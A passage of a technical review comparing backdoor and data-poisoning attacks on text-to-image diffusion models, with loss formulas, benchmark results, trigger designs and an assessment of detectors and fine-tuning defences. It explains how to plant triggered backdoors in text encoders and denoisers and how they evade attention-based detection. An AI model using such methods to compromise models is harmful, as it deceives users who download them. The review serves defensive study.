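Struppek and colleagues expected other encoders and image generators to be similarly vulnerable but left the tests to others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, repeated the attack and measured success rates of 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0% on version 2.1 and 79% on SDXL. Version 2.1 was still vulnerable to their own method, which adds a small correction to one layer of the text encoder, needs no training data and reached 98%. The 0% result therefore seems to come from something in the Rickrolling procedure, or from how they applied it to a different encoder.

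Stable Diffusion 3 is harder to attack because it has three text encoders. If an attacker distributes one altered encoder, the two clean ones still encode the user's real prompt. CLIP-L has 123 million parameters, CLIP-G has 695 million and T5-XXL has about 4.8 billion, or 85% of the total.

Stable Diffusion 3's training gives some idea of how the model should behave when only some of its encoders are backdoored. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stability AI's paper on the model, reports that each encoder was left out 46.3% of the time during training. If the omissions were independent, all three encoders were present in only about 15% of cases (0.537³) and all were absent in about 10% (0.463³). The finished model can therefore run with any subset of its encoders. In human comparisons with the full model, a version without T5 won 46% of the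 time for following the prompt, where 50% would be a tie, and 38% for text within the image. But when several encoders were present in training, they had presumably all received the same caption, so the denoiser was not trained to handle the conflicting encoder outputs it would get in a partly backdoored model.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues applied the Rickrolling losses to each of the three encoders separately and tested all seven combinations of altered and clean ones. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o". They set four goals:

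- replace the whole prompt, with five targets including a white teapot and a soldier fighting in a war;
- replace an object, turning a dog into a cat, a bird, sunglasses, a cup or a banana;
- change the style, for example to a pencil sketch;
- change an action, so that a person who should be pointing at an animal is holding, touching or kissing it.

For a complete override, altering both CLIP encoders succeeded in 70% of cases, and altering T5 as well raised this to 98%. This increase seems at odds with how little the model loses when T5 is removed. A likely explanation is that an unaltered T5 still supplies the original prompt, while a removed T5 supplies nothing.

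The other goals required altering fewer encoders. Altering CLIP-G alone replaced the object in 100% of cases. Style changes also reached 100%, but only when both CLIP encoders were altered. Action changes reached 76% with both CLIP encoders altered, and altering T5 as well did not raise the rate.

The choice of trigger may have made the object attack easier. Chen and colleagues put the Cyrillic letter inside the word "dog" itself, so the clean encoders received a misspelt word. They may have encoded "dog" only weakly, in which case their output would have done little to counteract CLIP-G's. In a complete override, only one word of the caption carries the trigger, and the clean encoders can still represent the rest. Some evidence suggests that a normally spelt trigger can also work through one encoder. Chen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues turned a dog into a cat in FLUX by attacking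 a single encoder, such as T5, and the trigger in that method can be the ordinary word "dog". However, turning a dog into a cat is easier than turning it into a banana.

Struppek and colleagues' attack, which trains an encoder to give one text the vectors of another, therefore also works on a model with a transformer denoiser and flow matching. Stable Diffusion 1 has only one text encoder, so altering it is enough for any goal. In Stable Diffusion 3, the number of encoders the attacker must alter depends on how much of the prompt they want to replace. A user who downloads a single bad encoder is exposed to a swapped object but much less to a complete override.

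### Small adapters, small tests

Retraining all three encoders changes 5.6 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters on the smallest set of encoders that worked for each goal. In the table, "full fine-tuning" means changing every parameter of those encoders.

| Goal | Encoders altered | Success, full fine-tuning | Success, adapters | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
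| Replace the whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5 | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Replace an object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Change the style | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Change an action | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

The adapters have 0.11% to 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders together, and they work about as well as full fine-tuning. They also worked on older models. For complete overrides, adapters and full fine-tuning both reached 98% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they reached 94% and 90% respectively on SDXL. The SDXL figures are higher than the 79% that Li and colleagues measured, but the two teams used different targets and judges.

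The differences between the two columns are too small to rank the methods. For overrides and styles, the test set was 50 MS-COCO captions, so one picture changes a target's result by two percentage points. For objects and actions, ChatGPT wrote simple prompts, such as a dog on a sofa. A 100% success rate on such scenes may not hold for a crowded street.

Chen and colleagues measured success automatically. They trained CLIP-based classifiers for objects and styles, and for overrides and actions they put a yes-or-no question to BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The action results depend heavily on BLIP-VQA's answers. A picture of a boy pointing at a dog may well show him touching it, yet the paper's table gives the unaltered model a success rate of exactly 0%. It would also help to know how often BLIP-VQA answers yes when the unaltered model is prompted directly for a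 boy holding a dog. If that rate were also about 76%, the attack would be working as well as the generator allows. Chen and colleagues suspect a limit of this kind, since the arrangement of bodies in a picture depends partly on the denoiser.

The evidence that clean prompts still work is also weaker than in the original study. In the experiments in the table, FID rose only slightly, from 24.5 to at most 26.0, but FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. The CLIP score for clean prompts stayed close to 15 in both the unaltered and the backdoored models, which is strangely low for images that match their captions. Struppek and colleagues got 15.7 for images unrelated to the text, and Chen and colleagues got 30.6 for the unaltered model on the override targets. The calculation may be wrong, so the stable score is little evidence that the backdoored model still follows ordinary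 prompts.

### Prompts without the trigger

Even a sound average over everyday captions can miss damage that affects only a few of them. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for such damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They planted a Rickrolling backdoor whose trigger was meant to turn pictures black and white. When they left out the trigger and asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the model produced a cat in colour.

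To measure the effect, they combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", which gave 120 prompts related to the target. Another 120 prompts used the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". For each prompt they computed a drift score from the clean and the backdoored encoder:

drift = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

A score of 0 means the backdoor has not changed the direction of the prompt's vector. On average, prompts about black-and-white pictures drifted 9.43 times as far as neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurs pictures and 1.50 for one that inserts a dog. Because neutral prompts hardly moved, these ratios have a very small denominator, so they show where the damage is concentrated better than they show how bad it is.

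The size of the effect is easier to judge from the pictures. Chen and Zhu generated each picture with both encoders from the same starting noise and compared the CLIP scores. For the black-and-white backdoor, scores fell significantly more for related prompts than for neutral ones (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). The largest drops were about 0.10, a third of the usual 0.30, but most prompts lost less.

The dog backdoor produced no significant difference (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu point to larger losses among its worst-affected prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the 5% mark, related prompts lost 0.026 and unrelated ones 0.023, and at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts lost slightly more.

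Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to competition between the two losses. The backdoor loss moves the encoder's vectors for triggered prompts towards the target's vector, while the utility loss keeps the vectors for ordinary prompts in place on average. Few training captions are close to the target, so the encoder can distort that area with little effect on the average. They found that small changes of wording near the target, such as "monochrome" for "grayscale", altered the drift more than similar changes elsewhere. The drift also ran mostly along a few directions. A style phrase can apply to any subject, which may be why style backdoors disturb more prompts than the dog backdoor.

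When Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white backdoor by training only the vector of one new token, related prompts kept nearly the same CLIP scores. This suggests that the damage comes from changing weights that many prompts share. They also fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions and saw little change, but they tested it on general prompts, so harmless fine-tuning might also disturb black-and-white prompts to some extent.

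Struppek and colleagues report a similarity of 0.98 on clean captions, which is compatible with the drift because very few MS-COCO captions ask for a black-and-white photo. The drift also limits what a prompt filter can do. Replacing the Cyrillic letters stops the trigger from working but leaves the encoder's weights altered, so a user who asks for a black-and-white cat may still get one in colour. Chen and Zhu propose realigning the encoder with a clean reference on a wide range of prompts, but anyone who has such a reference for Stable Diffusion 1 could more easily use it in place of the altered copy.

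## Backdoor methods compared in one benchmark

Struppek and colleagues reported no attack success rate for Rickrolling, and the teams that later measured one used different targets and judges, so their results can't be used to rank attacks. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine attacks and four defences using common tests. In many of the tests, the results were judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures. The benchmark figures below come from the paper's first version, released in February 2025, before it was presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

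### A common formula and five kinds of target

The benchmark describes each attack as an attempt to make the same kind of sum small:

total loss = trigger loss + utility loss

The trigger loss measures how far the output for an input with the trigger is from what the attacker wants, and the utility loss measures how much the model's behavior on all other inputs has changed. Rickrolling uses these two losses directly, and each compares the vectors of two text encoders. Other attacks compare predicted noise or the outputs of single layers.

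Lin and colleagues sort the attackers' aims into five types. For the prompt "A dog on the bench", a triggered model would produce:

- a fixed image, which is the same picture whatever the prompt;
- a patch, so that the dog on the bench has a small fixed image in one corner;
- a replaced object, such as a cat on the bench;
- an added object, such as a second animal next to the dog;
- an added style, such as a black-and-white photo of the dog on the bench.

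The backdoor types differ in how much of the prompt should still appear in the triggered image. A backdoor that produces a fixed image should override the whole prompt, while one that adds a patch should leave nearly all of the prompted content unchanged. The benchmark therefore reports both a success rate and a preservation rate, which measures how much of the rest of the prompt still appears in the triggered images.

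Three of the nine attacks, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and InviBackdoor, run on small unconditional models. These models generate images without a prompt, so the attacker hides the trigger in the starting noise. VillanDiffusion, which aims at a fixed image, has versions for both kinds of model. The other five (Rickrolling, BadT2I, the personalisation backdoors, EvilEdit and BiBadDiff) run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A high success rate on a small unconditional model is little evidence about Stable Diffusion, because attacks on the two kinds of model use different kinds of input.

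### What the attacks alter

BadT2I leaves the text encoder alone and trains the denoiser. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, developed it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like Rickrolling, it uses a frozen copy of the original network as a teacher. To turn dogs into cats, they took 250 captioned pictures of each animal from a LAION subset. They left the pictures as they were and changed only words in the captions of the cats. If ε_θ is the denoiser in training, ε̂ the frozen copy and [T] the trigger, the loss averages the following over many pictures and noise levels:

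L = λ · ‖ε_θ(z_cat, t, "[T] dog") − ε̂(z_cat, t, "cat")‖² + (1 − λ) · ‖ε_θ(z_dog, t, "dog") − ε̂(z_dog, t, "dog")‖²

The quoted words stand for whole captions, and z_cat and z_dog are noisy latents of cat and dog pictures. Suppose that for one number in a cat's latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.30 with the caption "cat", and the denoiser in training predicts 0.10 with "[T] dog". The squared error is 0.04, and training moves the 0.10 towards 0.30. The second term keeps ordinary dog prompts working. The trained model also drew a kitten when a triggered prompt asked for a puppy, although "puppy" had not appeared in the training captions. The backdoor apparently applied to the meaning of "dog" and not just to the word.

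Personalisation backdoors misuse a popular way of teaching Stable Diffusion a new subject, such as the user's own pet. The user trains the model on a handful of photographs and then calls up the subject with a new word. An attacker does the same with pictures that don't match the words, for example by pairing photographs of a cat with a phrase for a particular dog. DreamBooth fine-tunes the denoiser. Textual inversion trains only the new word's vector and leaves the network's shared weights untouched, as in Chen and Zhu's single-token backdoor.

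EvilEdit involves no training at all. It recalculates the matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values. If W is such a matrix, the attacker looks for a new matrix W′ that makes this sum small:

‖W′c_trigger − Wc_cat‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term pushes the layer's output for the trigger phrase toward the original layer's output for "cat". The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and λ sets the balance between them. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit requires no training images or captions. UCE edits the same matrices with a similar calculation, but to erase concepts rather than add a backdoor.

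The edit also shifts the layer's output for other words. For a word with vector x, the shift is proportional to x · c_trigger, the similarity between that word and the trigger. One edit with an unusual trigger should therefore do little harm elsewhere, but the shifts from hundreds of edits can add up.

### Turning a dog into a cat

In the benchmark's object-replacement test, the attacks try to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a cat in place of a dog. The table shows results for three of them.

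| Attack | Part altered | A cat appears | Rest of the prompt preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 40.3% | 82.2% |

Rickrolling has by far the highest success rate, but it removes almost everything else in the prompt, so it is of little use to an attacker who wants to put a cat on a bench and keep the bench. EvilEdit produces fewer cats but keeps most of the scene. Multiplying the two columns gives a crude index of how often a method would both insert the cat and keep the rest of the scene, if the two were independent. Rickrolling ranks last on this index at about 5%, compared with about 33% for BadT2I and 52% for EvilEdit.

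Rickrolling's 5.5% is largely a result of the target text Lin and colleagues gave it, "A photo of a cat". The encoder learned to replace the whole prompt with that text, which doesn't mention a bench. The other attacks only had to replace one word. Chen and colleagues treated these two goals as separate experiments. A fairer comparison would give Rickrolling a target text that keeps the rest of the caption.

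EvilEdit also took only 17 seconds to insert a backdoor, while Zhai and colleagues trained their object backdoors for 8,000 steps on four A100 graphics processors. BadT2I and Rickrolling had similar accuracy on clean prompts, at 83.9% and 83.4%.

The judge and the test prompts can change a success rate as much as the choice of method. Zhai and colleagues reported 65.8% for their dog-to-cat backdoor, against 40.3% in the benchmark. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained a classifier to recognise altered pictures, whereas the benchmark used version 1.5 with GPT-4o as the judge. Either difference, or a difference in training, could explain the gap. Zhai and colleagues also reported 73% for turning motorbikes into bicycles, so a ranking based on one pair of animals may not hold for other objects.

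Lin and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Rickrolling still produced a cat in 83.7% of cases and preserved 8.5% of the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the 0% that Li and colleagues measured on version 2.1, which uses the same text encoder, and suggests that their result came from how they applied the attack. However, some of the benchmark's figures for version 2.0 repeat in a way that suggests copying errors, so the exact drop from 96.8% deserves little weight.

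### Two ways to plant a patch

A patch is a much easier backdoor target than a cat because it looks the same every time, appears in the same place, and the denoiser doesn't have to fit it into the scene. Zhai and colleagues put one of three small images in the upper left corner, where it took up a sixteenth of the picture. Success rates ranged from 88.5% to 98.8% after 2,000 training steps, compared with 60.1% to 75.7% for style backdoors after 8,000. FID on clean prompts stayed within half a point of the original model's 12.97.

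In the benchmark, BadT2I's patch appeared in 99.6% of triggered pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but BiBadDiff's in only 34.1%.

| Attack | Patch appears | Rest of the prompt preserved | Accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| BiBadDiff | 34.1% | 25.7% | 19.5% |

In BadT2I, the attacker runs the training and can add a utility loss that preserves the model's behavior on ordinary prompts. The BiBadDiff attacker only supplies pictures with a patch and a wrong caption, which the victim then trains on with the usual loss. Because of this difference, the comparison doesn't isolate how hard it is to learn a patch.

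BiBadDiff's low accuracy on clean prompts matters more than its success rate, because a model that gets four out of five ordinary prompts wrong would not fool many users. The low accuracy also makes the 34.1% hard to interpret, since poor training could have damaged both the patch and the rest of the picture. A larger or more varied training set might change all three figures.

Even BadT2I's near-perfect patch result depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, its success fell to 67.7% and preservation to 67.1%, while clean accuracy rose to 90.9%. Both versions have a U-Net of about the same size, so a similar architecture doesn't guarantee a similar result. The doubts about the benchmark's Stable Diffusion 2.0 figures apply here too.

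### Looking for signs of a trigger

Two of the benchmark's four defences, Elijah and TERD, try to reconstruct the hidden noise pattern in unconditional models. The other two, T2IShield and small changes to the prompt, are for text-to-image models.

T2IShield uses cross-attention maps, which record how much each part of the picture draws on each word. In a normal picture, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog is and the map for "bench" where the bench is. With some backdoors, the trigger makes the maps for different words alike. A detector can flag a prompt when its maps differ too little from their average.

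In a picture with only four regions, the map for "dog" might have weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and the map for "bench" (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Their average is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), and each map lies 0.57 away from it. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.45, 0.1, 0.1, 0.35) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), each lies only 0.04 from their new average. A threshold between these distances separates the two cases, though real maps overlap more than the first pair does, even in harmless pictures.

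EvilEdit leaves no such signature. In the benchmark's attention maps for this attack, the words keep separate regions, as they do in a clean model. This would be expected if the edited layers process the trigger phrase much like an ordinary word such as "cat". BadT2I's triggers can also have fairly ordinary maps. Zhai and colleagues found that a dog-to-cat trigger attended mostly to the nose, whiskers and ears, while a style trigger attended to the whole picture. A detector based on similarity between maps therefore recognises one kind of backdoor, and a clean result doesn't rule out the others.

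T2IShield also tries to repair the model after it finds a trigger. In one of the benchmark's comparisons, accuracy on clean prompts fell to zero after this defence, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why. The result may be a testing error. If it is real, the low attack success is of no use, because the model no longer draws what clean prompts describe.

A defender can make small changes to the prompt, as Chew and colleagues tried against Rickrolling, without knowing how the model works inside. A trigger made of ordinary words is harder to defend against this way than a Cyrillic letter, because changes large enough to destroy it may also change what the user asked for.

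Lin and colleagues also compared activations, the values that pass between a network's layers, for clean and triggered prompts. Large differences in particular places can show where a backdoor acts. This visual comparison requires knowing the trigger, so it can't tell a user whether an unknown prompt is safe. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) develops the idea into a method for screening incoming prompts and reports that it works on both U-Nets and diffusion transformers. Attention-map detectors made for U-Nets would at least need adapting to the joint attention of the newer transformer models.

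The more recent attack in *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for the attention-based detectors. It plants many object swaps in one model by training the text encoder and the denoiser together. The paper tests two versions of T2IShield and two of DAA, a method that follows how attention changes during denoising. Across three datasets, T2IShield had F1 scores between 8% and 32%, and DAA between 20% and 66%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the detector finds. Even with no false alarms, an F1 of 8% would mean that the detector had found about 4% of the triggered prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the detectors' default settings, so thresholds tuned to Hydra might do better, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune them in advance.

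### Whether further training removes a backdoor

People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, but this may not remove a backdoor. Zhai and colleagues trained a BadT2I patch backdoor into a model for 4,000 steps, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary LAION pictures for another 10,000. They measured the mean squared error between the corner of each triggered picture and the intended patch. The error was still only 0.068 at the end, so the patch was largely intact.

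A likely reason is that ordinary captions don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to respond to it differently. The response changes only if the weights that produce it change for some other reason. Two further runs support this. When Zhai and colleagues put the trigger at random places in some of the captions, paired with normal pictures, the patch faded gradually. When they put it at the start, where the attack had placed it, the patch soon disappeared and the error matched that of a clean model. To remove a backdoor this way, a defender would first have to find the trigger and its position.

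Hydra's swaps were less durable. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model both by updating every weight and by training a LoRA adapter. In both cases, the backdoor's success rate fell steadily with more training, while accuracy on clean prompts held up. LoRA weakened the backdoor less, which fits its design, since it leaves the original weights fixed.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. A fixed patch is easy to learn and shares little with ordinary pictures, so normal training may leave it intact. An object swap uses concepts that also appear in ordinary prompts, so fine-tuning on pictures of dogs and cats could easily disturb it. Zhai and colleagues didn't run the persistence test on their own object swaps, which would have been the natural way to check this explanation.

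Wang and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when other attackers modify the same model. They planted Hydra first, then applied five other attacks in sequence, including Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit. In human judgements, Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.3%. Several of the other methods lost much of their effect when they were planted first. A user therefore can't assume that repeated modification has removed a backdoor, though an attacker has no guarantee that it will still work in later copies.

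### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.5

Hydra is also the broadest test here of whether a backdoor method works on newer models, but its main experiment uses Stable Diffusion 1.5. In that experiment, eight attackers apply the same method one after another, each with a separate share of 50 to 500 object swaps, such as turning sunglasses into a sandwich. The table shows the results on LAION prompts for the methods discussed above, scored with CLIP.

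| Method | Success, 50 swaps | Success, 500 swaps | Clean accuracy, 50 swaps | Clean accuracy, 500 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 75.2% | 19.3% | 56.2% | 18.6% |
| Rickrolling | 73.6% | 62.2% | 90.1% | 79.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 1.0% | 1.1% | 29.2% | 28.9% |
| Hydra | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 93.4% |

EvilEdit degrades sharply, and its FID on clean prompts rises from 40.1 to 80.9. Each edit may slightly shift the layer's response to other words, which would explain the rise. However, EvilEdit's figures are identical for all three datasets in the study, so they probably come from a single measurement. VillanDiffusion's near-zero success may be because it usually targets one fixed image rather than hundreds of different objects.

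Hydra limits the interference by searching for rare trigger words that affect other concepts as little as possible. It also trains on prompts in which the trigger appears with an ordinary picture. When random trigger words replaced the chosen ones, the success rate in human judgements was still 92.5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 98.3% to 45.3%.

Wang and colleagues then ran Hydra on two newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5, like Stable Diffusion 3, has a transformer denoiser and three text encoders.

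| Model | Success, human judges | Clean accuracy, human judges | Success, CLIP | Clean accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| SDXL | 96.6% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.7% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 92.1% |

Object swaps remain possible when a transformer replaces the U-Net. Together with Chen and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 3, this is good evidence that the newer design doesn't protect a model from someone who can alter its weights. But Hydra trains both the text encoder and the denoiser, so the test can't show which of them carries the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 3.5, or whether altering one text encoder would have been enough.

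Wang and colleagues ran only Hydra on SDXL and version 3.5, so their results also don't show whether the older attacks work on those models. This matters most for EvilEdit, which edits a kind of cross-attention layer that version 3.5 lacks. The first row of the table exactly matches Hydra's result with 50 swaps, so the newer models probably received 50 as well, and the claim that Hydra can handle 500 rests on tests of version 1.5.

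The small decline from one model to the next may not be real. People judged 100 pictures per model, with one person per picture. A 95% rate in a single sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, roughly the whole gap between versions 1.5 and 3.5. Wang and colleagues average over several runs, which should narrow the margin if each run had its own sample.

CLIP accuracy is the share of pictures whose similarity to the intended text exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at the 25th percentile of the scores for clean pictures. About 75% of those clean pictures should then pass, but the unaltered version 1.5 scores 95.9% on LAION prompts, so the threshold must have come from other pictures or a different calculation. The threshold is also set separately for each model, so a pass on version 3.5 may require a closer or looser match than a pass on version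 1.5.

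## Poisoned training images and how many it takes

Rickrolling, EvilEdit and Hydra assume an attacker who can change a model's weights. An attacker with less control can only publish images and wait for someone else to train on them. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Nightshade for this situation, and in 2023 they described it as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission. If a company trains on enough Nightshade-treated pictures of dogs, its model should draw cats when users ask for dogs.

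Nightshade corrupts a model's response to an ordinary word such as "dog", so everyone who types it gets the wrong animal. It isn't a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. The company training the model will probably notice this sooner than it would notice a hidden response to a Cyrillic "o", but an artist who wants to make unauthorised training expensive has no reason to hide the damage.

### Why a small number might be enough

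Shan and colleagues argue that a few hundred poisoned pictures can do harm even in a dataset of billions, since a model learns about dragons mainly from pictures with "dragon" in the caption, and there are few of those. They call this concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetics, over 92% of the concepts they counted each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240 pictures. Most concepts were still rare when they also counted pictures with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog".

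If 240 pictures are 0.04% of the dataset, the dataset has about 600,000 images. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned pictures of a concept that has 240 clean ones, the poisoned pictures make up 100 / 340, or 29%, of the pictures of that concept, but only 0.017% of the whole dataset. The next table repeats the calculation for other dataset sizes, with the concept's share of clean images fixed at 0.04%.

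| Training pairs | Clean images of the concept | Poisoned share of the concept | Poisoned share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 71% | 0.1% |
| 600,000 | 240 | 29% | 0.017% |
| 1 million | 400 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 600 million | 240,000 | 0.04% | 0.00002% |

The last row is roughly the size of the final subset that CompVis used for Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attacker would need about 100,000 poisoned pictures to reach 29% at that size. Because of concept sparsity, poisoning takes far fewer pictures than the size of the dataset suggests, but the number needed still grows with the dataset if success depends on the share of pictures that are poisoned rather than the count.

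### Mislabelled and optimised pictures

In the simple version of the attack, Shan and colleagues paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough to corrupt a concept. People can easily spot these pairs, and a filter that compares images with captions, like LAION's, would probably remove many of them.

The optimised version keeps a real photograph of a dog and its accurate caption. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the principle. A generator such as Stable Diffusion draws a picture of a cat, and the attacker then changes the dog's pixels so that a network extracts similar features from both pictures. If F is that network and δ the change, the attacker looks for a δ that makes this distance small while keeping the visible distortion below a limit:

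‖F(x_dog + δ) − F(x_cat)‖

This works on latent diffusion models because the denoiser learns from compressed latents rather than pixels. A change that people barely notice can move a photograph's latent a long way, so the denoiser trains on something that resembles a cat but is captioned "dog". The generated cats also resemble one another more than photographs from the web do, so training on them pushes the weights in a more consistent direction. With both improvements, fewer than 100 pictures could corrupt a concept in SDXL.

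Shan and colleagues tested four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) were already pretrained, and the team continued training them on 100,000 captioned images plus the poisoned ones. They used a CLIP classifier to check whether the generated images showed the wrong concept, and confirmed the results with human raters.

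The result with fewer than 100 pictures is hard to generalise because it came from continued training. If a concept made up 0.04% of the 100,000 pairs, it would have only 40 clean pictures, and 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them by more than two to one. On the other hand, these models had already learned from many pictures of real dogs, and the poison had to override that learning. The model that the team trained from scratch had no earlier training to override, but its training set was hundreds of times smaller than Stable Diffusion's.

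An artist usually can't know which model a company will train, so the poison has to work on models other than the one used to make it. Shan and colleagues made 200 poisoned pictures with one model and trained another on them. Success rates fell but stayed above 72%, and pictures made with SDXL transferred best. DeepFloyd, one of the four models tested, generates pixels directly and has no latent autoencoder, so the poison must do more than exploit the quirks of one autoencoder. All four models came out in 2023 or earlier, and none combines a transformer with flow matching, unlike Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

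### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Poisoning "dog" also damages the model's pictures of wolves and puppies. The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, and the denoiser processes them all with the same weights, so changing the network's response to "dog" also changes its response to nearby vectors. EvilEdit's edits have the same effect. With 100 poisoned pictures, Shan and colleagues measured a success rate of 85% on the poisoned concept in SDXL, 76% on its closest neighbours and about 5% on the great majority of other concepts.

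Wu, Yu and colleagues independently found a similar spread in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They used poisoning to make ordinary prompts, such as one for a photo of a cat, produce unsafe pictures. The attack worked, but it also affected prompts they had not targeted, and they identified similarity between concepts as an important cause. This supports Shan and colleagues' explanation, although it doesn't repeat their experiment.

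When many people poison different concepts, the combined damage can stop the model from producing any meaningful pictures. In their study of Hydra, Wang and colleagues call this "implosion" and attribute it to the model learning conflicting associations between words and images. They designed Hydra to avoid implosion, but other researchers have designed attacks to cause it, and it would count as a success for artists using Nightshade.

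### Poison with accurate captions

An attacker can sometimes poison a model without pairing images with the wrong captions. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated for plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". They used the same effect to spread brand logos by blending a logo into each training picture and leaving the caption unchanged.

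Like Nightshade, this attack has no trigger, but it affects prompts in general rather than one concept. Each training pair looks correct on its own, so a reviewer would notice the problem only after seeing the same logo in many images. Jang and colleagues tested the case where people download a shared dataset for fine-tuning, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of a logo in a small fraction of a web-scale dataset.

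Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) present SilentBadDiffusion, a backdoor attack triggered by a text prompt, in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. In their scenario, the attacker is a copyright owner who wants a model to reproduce a particular picture so that they can sue the company that trained the model. The attacker divides the picture into about five elements and describes each in a short phrase. Each poisoned image shows one element in an otherwise new scene, and its caption includes the phrase for that element. A prompt that lists all the phrases then makes the model put the elements back together.

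For example, one target might be a blue bird with a red hat and a yellow umbrella. The training data would contain the hat on a new character and the umbrella in a street, but no image close to the target. BiBadDiff relies on wrong captions, but every caption here is accurate, so a filter that checks whether captions match their images would detect little.

The team counted a generated picture as a copy if its similarity to the target exceeded 0.5 on SSCD, a copy-detection network. The most similar poisoned images averaged about 0.44. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The team supports it with an example from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI that scored 0.47, although that picture would not count as a copy under their rule.

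### The number of pictures or their share

SilentBadDiffusion provides some of the best evidence on whether the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share of the training set. In one experiment, the team kept an average of 118 poisoned pictures and added more clean ones. In another, they kept 10,000 clean pictures and removed some of the poisoned ones. Both experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table combines their results.

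| Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Poisoned share | Copies among generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

The attack's success rate closely follows the share of training pictures that are poisoned. With 36 poisoned pictures among 10,000 clean ones, the attack did almost as well as with 118 among 30,000. With 60,000 clean pictures, about one generated picture in a hundred was a copy. That may be enough for a lawsuit, since the attacker can keep generating pictures until a copy appears. But the trend gives little reason to expect the same 118 pictures to work among hundreds of millions.

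### Whether stronger models are easier to poison

The title of the SilentBadDiffusion paper makes the broader claim that better models are easier to attack. Wang, Shen and colleagues reason that the attack depends on a model's ability to remember elements and combine them according to a prompt, and that a better model should do both more reliably. They fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion 1 with 10% poisoned data, using Pokémon characters as targets in one test and images generated by Midjourney in the other.

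| Version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney | First copy, Pokémon (epochs) | First copy, Midjourney (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% | 53.4 | 50.7 |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% | 51.9 | 44.1 |

Versions 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 were clearly easier to attack than 1.1, but the order among those three means little. The main experiments used 20 target pictures. If this comparison did too, a single target going from complete failure to complete success would change a version's average by 5 points, which is more than any gap among the three.

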